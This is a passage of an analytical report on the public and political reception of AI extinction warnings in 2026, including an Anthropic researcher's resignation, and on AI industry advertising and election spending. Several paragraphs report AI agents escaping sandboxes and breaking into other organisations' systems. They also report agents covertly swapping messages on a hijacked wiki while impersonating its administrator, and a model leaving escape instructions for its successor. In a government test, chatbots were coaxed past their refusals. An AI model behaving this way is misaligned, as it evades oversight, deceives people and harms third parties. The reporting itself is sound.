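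Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the warning on Wednesday. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) adds that Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton was not entirely independent, since he had been on the same British team as Coxon at the International Mathematical Olympiad and had himself left Anthropic in late August.

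Without Hubinger's post, Anthropic could have presented Coxon as a junior employee who had misunderstood his colleagues. Coxon had claimed that insiders believe AI could kill everyone, and that they are right to believe it. Hubinger could confirm the first claim, at least for himself, though his ten-year horizon was longer than Coxon's. He could only offer an opinion on the second. Some coverage treated the two claims as one, so when a senior employee confirmed what people at Anthropic feared, he seemed to be confirming that the danger was real.

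Coxon gave interviews to Axios, *Wired* and *Time*, and appeared on Fox News with Bret Baier and on CNN with Anderson Cooper. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could not gain from raising the company's value. He still had shares in OpenAI, but strict limits on AI companies would probably reduce their value.

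### The political response

Republicans and Democrats both reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that he was convening senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which years of hearings had failed to do.

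That probably gives the post too much credit. Politicians had been pressing the companies all summer. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes questions that House Democrats sent to OpenAI a month before Coxon resigned, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Amodei's essay calling on the industry to slow down appeared four days after the post, but he had already signed the employees' letter in July. Coxon may have sped up these efforts and made them more visible, but he did not start them.

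The agreement between the parties also had limits. President Trump said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some people on the right claimed that Coxon was a plant meant to frighten lawmakers into regulating the industry. Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, quotes *The Washington Post*'s judgement that the claim had little evidence behind it. Althouse was suspicious of how quickly leading Democrats had shared the post, and regretted that AI risk was becoming a partisan issue like climate change.

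### The missing evidence

Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) reports that Lorenz criticized him for giving no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct, and that she predicted public fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini broadly agreed and wanted documents, names or a project that somebody could stop, but she also thought an account without details might make it easier for other researchers to speak up.

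The objection is correct but incomplete. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. He also rejects the whistleblower label, saying he only said in public what researchers say in private. His evidence therefore consisted of incidents the companies had already disclosed and testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, which was not enough for a regulator to open a case. But he offered more of a remedy than some critics acknowledged, since his thread discussed agreements on pace and a temporary ban.

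In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI companies, accepts that Coxon's three years inside the two companies qualify him to say what people there think. But he considers the forecast of extinction within a few years speculative and outside Coxon's expertise, and complains that the media too rarely distinguishes inside knowledge from speculation. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is harsher about the numbers insiders were exchanging, comparing them to late-night talk in a student dormitory because nobody has a method for calculating them. But it also warns left-leaning critics against dismissing everything as a scare tactic.

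Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also revived the 2023 complaint about present harms, arguing that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, blamed journalists for repeating round numbers, seldom asking for evidence, and accepting a single researcher's warning too easily. CNN had complained in 2023 that newsrooms did too little with a warning from hundreds of experts. Both complaints can be right, since one is about the amount of coverage and the other about scrutiny.

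### Help from a publicity firm

Two weeks after the resignation, Pirate Wires, a publication about Silicon Valley, reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon as his post spread. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says the Pirate Wires report relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. On Fox News that day, Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and Coxon answered, "Not at all."

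DEY. represents Yudkowsky and works with MIRI. Its clients have also included Timnit Gebru, one of the researchers who objected to the pause letter in 2023, so it does not serve only people who fear extinction. RedState, a conservative site, considered Coxon's answer to Baier untrue in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). Coxon told *The Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, and acknowledged a group chat of about ten people who helped spread it. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

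If the report is accurate, Coxon's answer on Fox was at best misleading. The email doesn't establish that DEY. planned his resignation, because it dates from the day after the post. However, the firm had reportedly booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement, which would mean it knew the announcement was coming. Coxon has said he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice.

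Organised help could explain some of the interviews and the early sharing, but it doesn't explain more than 100 million views well. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that if it did, the AI industry, which has far more money, would have bought itself a better reputation. Publicists had also promoted Yudkowsky and Soares's book without a similar result.

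### Four departures compared

The table lists Coxon's resignation alongside those of Hinton, Sutskever, Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" when he left in February 2026.

| Who left | Standing | Evidence offered | Recent incidents | Public mood | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Pioneer of the field | His own change of mind about how soon general AI might arrive | None comparable | Amazement at ChatGPT | Worldwide coverage, and a reference point for years |
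| Sutskever and Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Chief scientist, and joint head of a safety team | Leike's account of OpenAI's priorities; none from Sutskever | Altman's removal and return | Little organised opposition to data centres | 6.1 million views for Leike's post |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety researcher | A general warning | None on the scale of that summer's | Opinion turning against data centres | About 1 million views in two days |
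| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Unknown pretraining researcher | What colleagues believed, plus public incidents | Several break-ins by AI models | Majority opposition to data centres | 115 million views in about a day |

Neither seniority nor evidence determined how much attention the five received. Coxon was the least prominent of them, and Leike, who made the most specific complaint about an employer, got a small fraction of the attention Coxon did. Coxon's claim was far more frightening than Leike's, which may have helped, but Sharma also wrote that the world was in danger, and far fewer people read it.

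### Data centres or hacking

Lichtenberg, writing for Fortune, thinks opposition to data centres had prepared the audience, because people who already resented AI companies were ready to believe the worst of them. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. By early 2026 polls had begun to show majorities against them, largely because of electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of that year. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it.

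The rival explanation, which Coxon himself favours, is the summer's hacking incidents. When *Wired* asked why his statement had succeeded where similar ones had failed, he said it was basically a question of timing and pointed to recent sandbox escapes. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), written the day after the resignation, reported that another incident had come to light only days before. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to swap messages and had impersonated its administrator by replacing one letter of his username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and obscures other problems. But the word was in headlines for months, and readers who had seen it would have found Coxon's warning easier to picture.

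Sharma's resignation is the most useful comparison. He left the same company seven months earlier, just as opinion was turning against data centres, and his warning got about a million views in two days, far fewer than Leike's had in 2024. If resentment of data centres were the main cause, Sharma's warning should have drawn more views than Leike's. That resentment grew between February and September, but the bigger change was that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. This favours the hacking explanation, although the two resignations also differed in that Sharma left to pursue poetry and no senior colleague announced the next day that he was right.

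The subject of Coxon's warning also fits the incidents better. He wrote about systems that could hack anything and escape control, and his thread mentioned Hugging Face but not electricity bills. A homeowner who opposes a data centre because it will raise her bills has no particular reason to think that the software inside will kill her, though she may be more willing to share a post that attacks the company building it. Newspapers in Greece and Turkey reported the resignation almost immediately. American electricity prices are unlikely to have made their readers more receptive to the story, but those newspapers may simply have followed a sensation in the United States.

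Opposition to data centres probably explains more of the political response. A senator takes little risk by criticising AI companies when voters are angry about the companies' buildings, whatever he thinks about extinction. Forlini mentions both explanations, and they are compatible.

Neither is enough alone, as the employees' letter and Benton's departure from Anthropic show. The letter appeared after the first break-in and had more than a thousand signatories. Benton, who worked on safety, left in late August, less than two weeks before Coxon, when the incidents and the anger about data centres were already in the news. He has since written that the companies are racing to build machines smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". His departure did not attract comparable attention, though he may have said less about it at the time.

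Part of the difference may be luck. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible when they hear it repeated, so they repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. A cascade can begin because one well-known account happens to share a post at the right moment. It can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so Coxon's 115 million views are no evidence that he is more likely than Sharma to be right.

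Researchers could test the two explanations more directly. If data centres were the main cause, searches for Coxon's name should have risen most in American counties with a disputed project. If hacking was the main cause, people who had already heard of the Hugging Face attack should have been more likely to share his post than otherwise similar people who hadn't. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

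### Warnings that nobody remembers

These famous cases are a poor guide to what gets attention, because they leave out the warnings that were ignored. Suppose that 20 researchers left AI companies between 2023 and 2026 with public warnings that mentioned a recent incident, and that one of them became famous. Anyone who studied only that case would conclude that mentioning an incident attracts attention. Including the other 19 would suggest that it usually doesn't. No complete list of such departures seems to exist, so nobody knows how many warnings went unnoticed.

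Four departures are also too few to separate the effects of the many things that changed between them. Hacking incidents, hostility to data centres, more capable models and the companies' plans to sell shares to the public all coincided in 2026. Success is hard to compare too, because Hinton made his announcement in a newspaper interview, which has no equivalent to a count of views on X. A view may last only a second, and view counts don't measure how many people understood the warning, believed it or remembered it a month later.

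### October to December 2026

Coxon's warning stayed in the news partly because public officials gave him new places to repeat it. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited him while members were considering a package of AI bills. Unlike a post on X, a hearing gives reporters a date, a transcript and company representatives who have to answer questions in public.

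In late September the Republican senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed up a bill, introduced in 2025, to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. He sought unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. It would forbid companies to retaliate against staff who disclose security weaknesses, violations of the law or a failure to respond to a specific danger. The bill would have done little for Coxon, who resigned voluntarily and disclosed nothing of the kind, but it could encourage the more specific testimony that Lorenz and Krietzberg found missing from his post.

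Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that 20 House Democrats had written to Sam Altman about safety researchers OpenAI had fired. The lawmakers asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight.

The next prominent warning came from a government agency and contained the specific evidence that Coxon's had lacked. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan a terrorist attack. All four refused at first but later gave potentially harmful information about targets, equipment and methods. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who had requested the tests, planned hearings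 in the new Congress. OpenAI replied that the agency had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its safeguards. The two sides could argue about how a particular product behaved, whereas they could hardly argue that way about a 10% chance of extinction. But the report was about misuse, so it did little to support or refute Coxon's fear that AI would escape human control.

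The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. In August, House Democrats had wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath but needed the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it. From 3 January 2027 they will be able to summon witnesses themselves. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of what lawmakers say they will investigate. Its entries for late November and 1 December include Google's treatment of schools that turn off AI for their students, the export of Nvidia's chips to China and the government's use of surveillance technology. Any hearings on superintelligence will have to compete with those subjects for the committees' time.

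## Advertising by AI companies and the political groups they fund

Advertising lets AI companies reach people who don't watch congressional hearings. In 2026 several of them bought commercials during the Super Bowl, and Anthropic also advertised during the World Cup. Some of the industry's founders and investors paid for election advertisements, many of which did not mention AI.

### "There's hope in hard questions"

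Anthropic announced the gloomiest of these commercials on 9 July 2026. It opens with a sharp piano note and a burning house, while people ask questions about AI in voiceover. According to *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026), when somebody asks whether AI can be trusted, the film shows what looks like surveillance footage, with software scanning every face in a crowd. Another voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones.

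Anthropic's Claude film is two minutes long, according to ContentGrip's *Anthropic’s new Claude film bets on “hard questions” as a brand stance*, and its mood changes about halfway through. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* quotes questions from both halves. Early on, a speaker wonders what it would mean to work if AI took almost all of the jobs. Later speakers hope that AI might cure diseases, or make them better teachers and mothers, and one asks, "What if we started to be more human again?" The film's tagline is "There's hope in hard questions".

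The commercial aired during the quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland, so it reached many people who were not looking for an argument about AI. Anthropic said in *Inviting hard questions* (2026) that it needed to understand the public's hopes and concerns to act in the public interest. It had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users. It invited people to send in their hardest questions and promised to report publicly on what it did about them and where it fell short.

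Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, wrote on X, "i thought this was satire". Another popular post mocked the idea of using a half-second shot of 300 gravestones to raise the question of stopping superintelligence. Fast Company Middle East reported that many people found the questions "a bit rich" coming from a company that was itself developing AI very fast.

The mockery had some basis. A month earlier, in a post quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic had argued for keeping open the option of slowing or temporarily stopping frontier AI development so that society and safety research could catch up. The commercial turned this position into a question about brakes that nobody answered. A football fan could learn from it that Anthropic takes the worry seriously, but not what the company wants governments to do.

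These reactions don't show what the World Cup audience thought, because people who post about a commercial are unlikely to be typical of those who watched it. A randomised experiment could measure the film's effect, but in its announcement Anthropic described only surveys it had done beforehand.

### Jokes, reassurance and a provocation

Five months earlier, Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. They showed a fictional chatbot interrupting its own advice with sales pitches. Muse by Clios' *You Won't Find Ads In Claude AI, Says Anthropic's Big Game Ad* describes one in which a man doing pull-ups asks how to get a six-pack quickly and the chatbot recommends insoles to make him taller. In another, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother and the chatbot pitches a dating site. In the campaign, Anthropic said that advertisements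 were coming to AI but promised that Claude would not have them. Creative Salon's *Claude Asks The Big Questions In Darkly Comedic Films* put the expected audience at 120 million.

Altman laughed at the commercials but called them "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had said it would never insert advertisements into answers in the way they showed. His complaint gave Anthropic more free publicity. The campaign later won the Film Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's best-known awards, which shows that others in advertising admired it. According to Fortune (2026), the marketing professor Scott Galloway argued that it worked because so many people use chatbots as therapists. Neither the prize nor his opinion shows that the commercials changed viewers' minds.

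The other AI commercials during the game were more cheerful. In *The AI Super Bowl*, a post on an agency's blog, Ralphsmith (2026) accused them of talking down to an anxious public. In Amazon's Alexa commercial, the actor Chris Hemsworth made light of people's fears. A Genspark commercial celebrated taking the day off without mentioning that an employer might then realise it didn't need you. OpenAI told viewers, "You can just build things." Ralphsmith also criticised Anthropic's campaign, arguing that it hurt the whole industry because a creepy chatbot might put viewers off all chatbots, including Claude.

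Agencies now have modest expectations for such commercials. In Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?*, a strategist at Mother, the agency behind both of Anthropic's campaigns, said that some consumer AI campaigns aim only for "a couple notches above apathy". Another agency's strategist advised leaving out the term "AI" and showing what the product does. A company that follows this advice has no reason to mention risk.

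Artisan, a San Francisco start-up that sells software for finding customers, took the opposite approach. Its early slogans, such as "Be more productive", attracted little attention. In October 2024 it began putting up billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans", and later extended the campaign to Times Square and bus stops across Manhattan. Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, told a reporter that the people who saw the billboards in the street mattered less than those who would photograph and share them.

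IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* reports that Artisan spent less than $50,000 on the Manhattan placements and claimed hundreds of millions of online impressions from them. Carmichael-Jack said the company also got thousands of death threats. These are the company's own figures, and an impression can be just a post passing across someone's screen. Still, hundreds of news articles about a company of 35 people are hard to explain without the slogan. Bernie Sanders also responded, asking on X how the displaced workers would survive. Carmichael-Jack admitted that the slogan was "mostly just for attention", and Artisan was trying to hire another 22 people.

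### Are warnings a kind of marketing?

Artisan deliberately used fear to get publicity, and many critics suspect larger AI companies of doing the same when they warn of extinction. They argue that these warnings make a product more attractive, because anything that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and that a company looks responsible when it warns about its own technology. They also say that while politicians worry about the distant future, they neglect to regulate the harm that AI does now.

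The claim about power is plausible for some warnings. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's latest model, Mythos, had found tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities and that governments, banks and technology firms had little time to fix them. A bank's head of security would have good reason both to fear such a model and to want to use it. A prediction that AI will kill everyone is a much weaker sales pitch, because it gives a manager choosing software for a call centre no reason to prefer one company's product to another's.

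Alarm may also put customers off. *Marketing Brew* reported that news about mass extinction hadn't helped agencies to sell AI. After the backlash against data centres, the investor Mark Cuban warned AI companies that "being hated is not good for business". Companies that depend on consumers probably have more to lose than those that sell to businesses. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers at the start of 2026, and a business may care more about whether Claude can write its software than about whether the public dislikes AI.

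There is better evidence that Anthropic markets itself as responsible. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025) described the "Keep thinking" campaign as an attempt to present Claude as a safe way to solve hard problems. When the Super Bowl commercials came out, Anthropic's head of brand marketing said that people want an AI they can trust. This marketing works only if customers believe both that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic has its own AI under control. Evan Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence makes the second harder to believe. Fast Company Middle East also pointed out that a company that calls itself the better choice will be judged by that standard in everything it does later.

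Kayser-Bril argues that warnings about AI displace rules. He notes that US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. He also compares the warnings to Elon Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, a proposed transport system of capsules in tubes, which he says Musk used to undermine plans for high-speed rail in California.

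Official language did change between 2021 and 2023, but ChatGPT was released in the same period, which gave politicians another reason to think about more capable AI. The article counts showed that extinction remained a minor subject in the news compared with job losses and discrimination. In his comparison with nuclear power, Kayser-Bril himself says that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. If frightening the public were a good way to avoid regulation, it is odd that no earlier dangerous industry tried it. Andrew Ng's account, in which public fear of nuclear power led to stifling regulation, also suggests that the tactic could backfire.

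Anyone making this argument also has to account for warnings from people who don't benefit. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he left Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton gave up his job at Google. MIRI sells no AI, and the treaty it proposes would shut down much of the companies' business. They may have books to sell or donors to satisfy, but they would not profit from more sales of Claude. Their warnings show that the fear did not start in a marketing department. Some executives who repeat it may still be insincere, and even a company that believes a warning can find it useful.

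Executives' motives also don't show whether their warnings are true. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Researchers could test the marketing theory by checking whether executives' warnings cluster around product launches and fundraising, and whether the warnings stop when public alarm starts to cost the executives money. This would be more informative than further debate about who is sincere.

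### The donors behind the election advertisements

Most of the industry's election money went through super PACs. These American political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums, but they may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. They must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Nonprofits called 501(c)(4)s may also campaign, but they don't have to name their donors. Each of the two main AI political networks combined several super PACs with a 501(c)(4).

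Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants a single, light set of federal rules to override stricter state laws. It copied the strategy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a summary of FEC filings, lists the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as the largest donors, with $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, but OpenAI itself is not listed as a donor.

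Public First formed in response and supports candidates who want stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic early in 2026. Citation Needed's *Public First* also records personal donations from Anthropic staff, including $1 million from Amodei and $400,000 from Jan Leike, whose resignation from OpenAI drew attention two years earlier. The network is not hostile to AI, and most of the money on both sides came from people in technology.

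For Leading the Future, the table uses the FEC data in Citation Needed's summary. For Public First, it adds the spending in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, which cover filings up to 1 December. *Transformer* has funders who worry about AI, but its tracker pulls its figures automatically from the FEC. The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

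| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Reported spending on federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Total midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
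| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The reported spending is lower than the totals partly because FEC figures leave out campaigns for state office. Leading the Future's network, for example, spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

Fundraising announcements also need careful reading. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's summary, which runs to November, shows about $81 million for the super PACs. NOTUS explained that an earlier total of $125 million included nonprofits, whose accounts the FEC does not publish. NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed", so some of it may have been pledged but not yet received.

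Anthropic's contribution is harder to trace. *Transformer* has reported that the company's donation can't be used to influence elections. If so, the roughly $23 million that Public First Action passed to the two super PACs in the table came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Anthropic's money could still have freed up those donations by paying for the nonprofit's other work. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Anthropic's contribution higher, at half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised by September.

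The filings also reveal little about who made the advertisements. In a complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, accused Think Big and American Mission of concealing whom they were really paying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported the allegation that more than 90% of the groups' spending had gone to two Delaware companies that registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

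Payments to online influencers are difficult to track. If a super PAC pays a contractor, which then pays a YouTuber, the super PAC may report only its payment to the contractor. Build American AI could pay a creator to praise AI or warn about China, and the FEC would generally not require a report if the video mentioned no candidate. Companies are sometimes more open. Anthropic said publicly that it was working with influencers and podcasters on its "Keep thinking" campaign, though it did not say how much it paid them.

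### Advertisements about anything but AI

The advertisements were mostly about ordinary politics. Public First's side ran one for Celeste Maloy, a Republican in Utah, that said, "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down,'" according to a report carried by ArcaMax. An advertisement for Val Hoyle, a Democrat in Oregon, praised her for standing up to drug companies. NBC News found that Think Big's advertisements in Illinois praised two former members of Congress for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

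Leading the Future's first advertisement, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober, called him a "Trump conservative". The closest it came to mentioning AI was a reference to investment in American technology (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

The networks wanted to elect particular people to Congress, and the arguments most likely to do that were about Trump or healthcare, so they had little need to change anyone's opinion of AI. Voters who saw the ads learned almost nothing about the technology, and many could not have guessed that the AI industry was paying for them, even from a disclosure that named "Jobs and Democracy PAC".

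Leading the Future criticised Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in Manhattan, for having worked at the data company Palantir. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's own backers, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Jobs and Democracy defended Bores with an advertisement about right-wing billionaires and immigration raids.

### The race in Manhattan

Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed. As a New York State Assembly member, he had been the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to be more open about safety. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. Supporters of AI safety spent more than $19 million to help him, including $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%, with most of the votes counted.

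The chronology in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* makes it doubtful that his loss was a victory for the industry's advertising. Between November 2025, when Leading the Future entered the race, and the day before the vote, Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% to 31%, while Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%. Bores trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April and by no more than four in the May polls, some of which put him ahead. He also gained free news coverage as the candidate that AI billionaires wanted to stop. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had already judged that the attack was helping him.

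Bores's rise doesn't prove that the attack backfired either, since his own side's advertising and the fading of other candidates could also explain it. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The attack advertisements might have lowered Bores's support by several points and the publicity might have raised it by as much, which would look the same as if neither had any effect.

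The industry also failed to get a friendly congressman. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and said in his victory speech that he would not take direction from either of the AI companies involved in the race. Leading the Future also hoped to frighten other politicians away from regulating AI, and the election result doesn't show whether it succeeded.

### Why winning proves so little

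Leading the Future's record of 41 wins from 48 is weak evidence that its advertisements worked, because many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that the group was supporting Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both of whom were already front-runners with Trump's endorsement. If each of the 48 had an 85% chance of winning without the group's help, about 41 would be expected to win anyway.

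The network did worse in competitive races, where most of its candidates lost, according to a *WIRED* finding relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. About half of that came from Building the Future, a super PAC the network launched in October to support data centres. The defeats are no better evidence of the spending's effect than the victories, because Democrats did well across the country and Graham might have lost by more without the money.

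Public First's lower success rate could mean that its advertisements were worse or that it chose closer races. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican arm spent $857,000 on Scott Singer and $740,000 against one of his rivals. The Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported with more than $300,000 in the primary, won the seat. It is unclear from this one result whether Public First's money was wasted or made a hopeless contest closer.

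The two networks sometimes backed the same candidate. Public First ran advertisements for Byron Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. Leading the Future, which also backed Donalds, wants that override. Donalds won, then came out in favour of state regulation, as Public First wanted.

Journalists often treat a win that followed advertisements as one the advertisements caused. The Texas Tribune wrote that about $372,000 in airtime helped Gober win his nomination. That may be true, but showing it would require an estimate of how he would have done without the airtime. Researchers could compare voters in the same district who live on opposite sides of the boundary between two television markets, only one of which showed the advertisements. If the advertisements helped, support for Gober should be higher on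 the side that saw them, after accounting for any difference between the two areas before the campaign.

The timing of the spending suggests that the networks saw little to gain in the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis of FEC records by *The Intercept*, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future said that it could do more in primaries because advertising there makes candidates better known and can shape their approach to AI policy (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). *The Intercept* thought that both networks had pulled back once it was clear how much voters disliked AI and data centres. These explanations could both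 be true, since few voters know the candidates in a primary and an unpopular industry has good reason to avoid a more visible contest.

Advertisements can also buy influence without changing votes. A new member of Congress may take a donor's phone call, and a group that wants to stop a bill needs fewer supporters in Congress than one that wants to pass it. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. But Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members to fear their voters more than the industry's money.

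Some of the donors have changed their minds. After the Manhattan race, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million amid protests by OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only named Democrat among Leading the Future's funders, said in October that he would not give again. A new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, has raised money from current and former OpenAI staff to oppose the industry's candidates. It spent more than $1 million against each of two congressional candidates in 2026, and both lost. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

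## Advertising and sponsored video by groups that warn about AI

The two AI political networks filled their election advertisements with Trump, healthcare and immigration. Groups that warn about AI have also bought advertisements about AI itself, with far less money. Their difficulty is that most people who worry about AI don't worry much about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

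### Different clips for Fox and CNN

The Alliance for Secure AI is an advocacy group that wants both parties to support regulation. It began a six-figure campaign in the Washington area on 30 June 2025, while Congress was arguing over AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes two television spots made from clips of well-known people. In the spot for Fox News and Newsmax, Senator Ted Cruz asks Elon Musk the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk answers, "Likely 20 percent." Steve Bannon then warns that tech workers will lose their jobs. In the spot for CNN and MSNBC, the podcaster Ezra Klein predicts unprecedented disruption to the labour market, and Bernie Sanders says today's jobs won't exist in 10 or 15 years.

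Viewers of each spot heard the warning from people they probably already trusted, and the Alliance didn't have to make any claims of its own. According to The Hill, both versions mentioned job losses, but only the conservative one mentioned extinction. This fits the pattern in news coverage, where right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones. But the group may simply have liked the exchange between Cruz and Musk.

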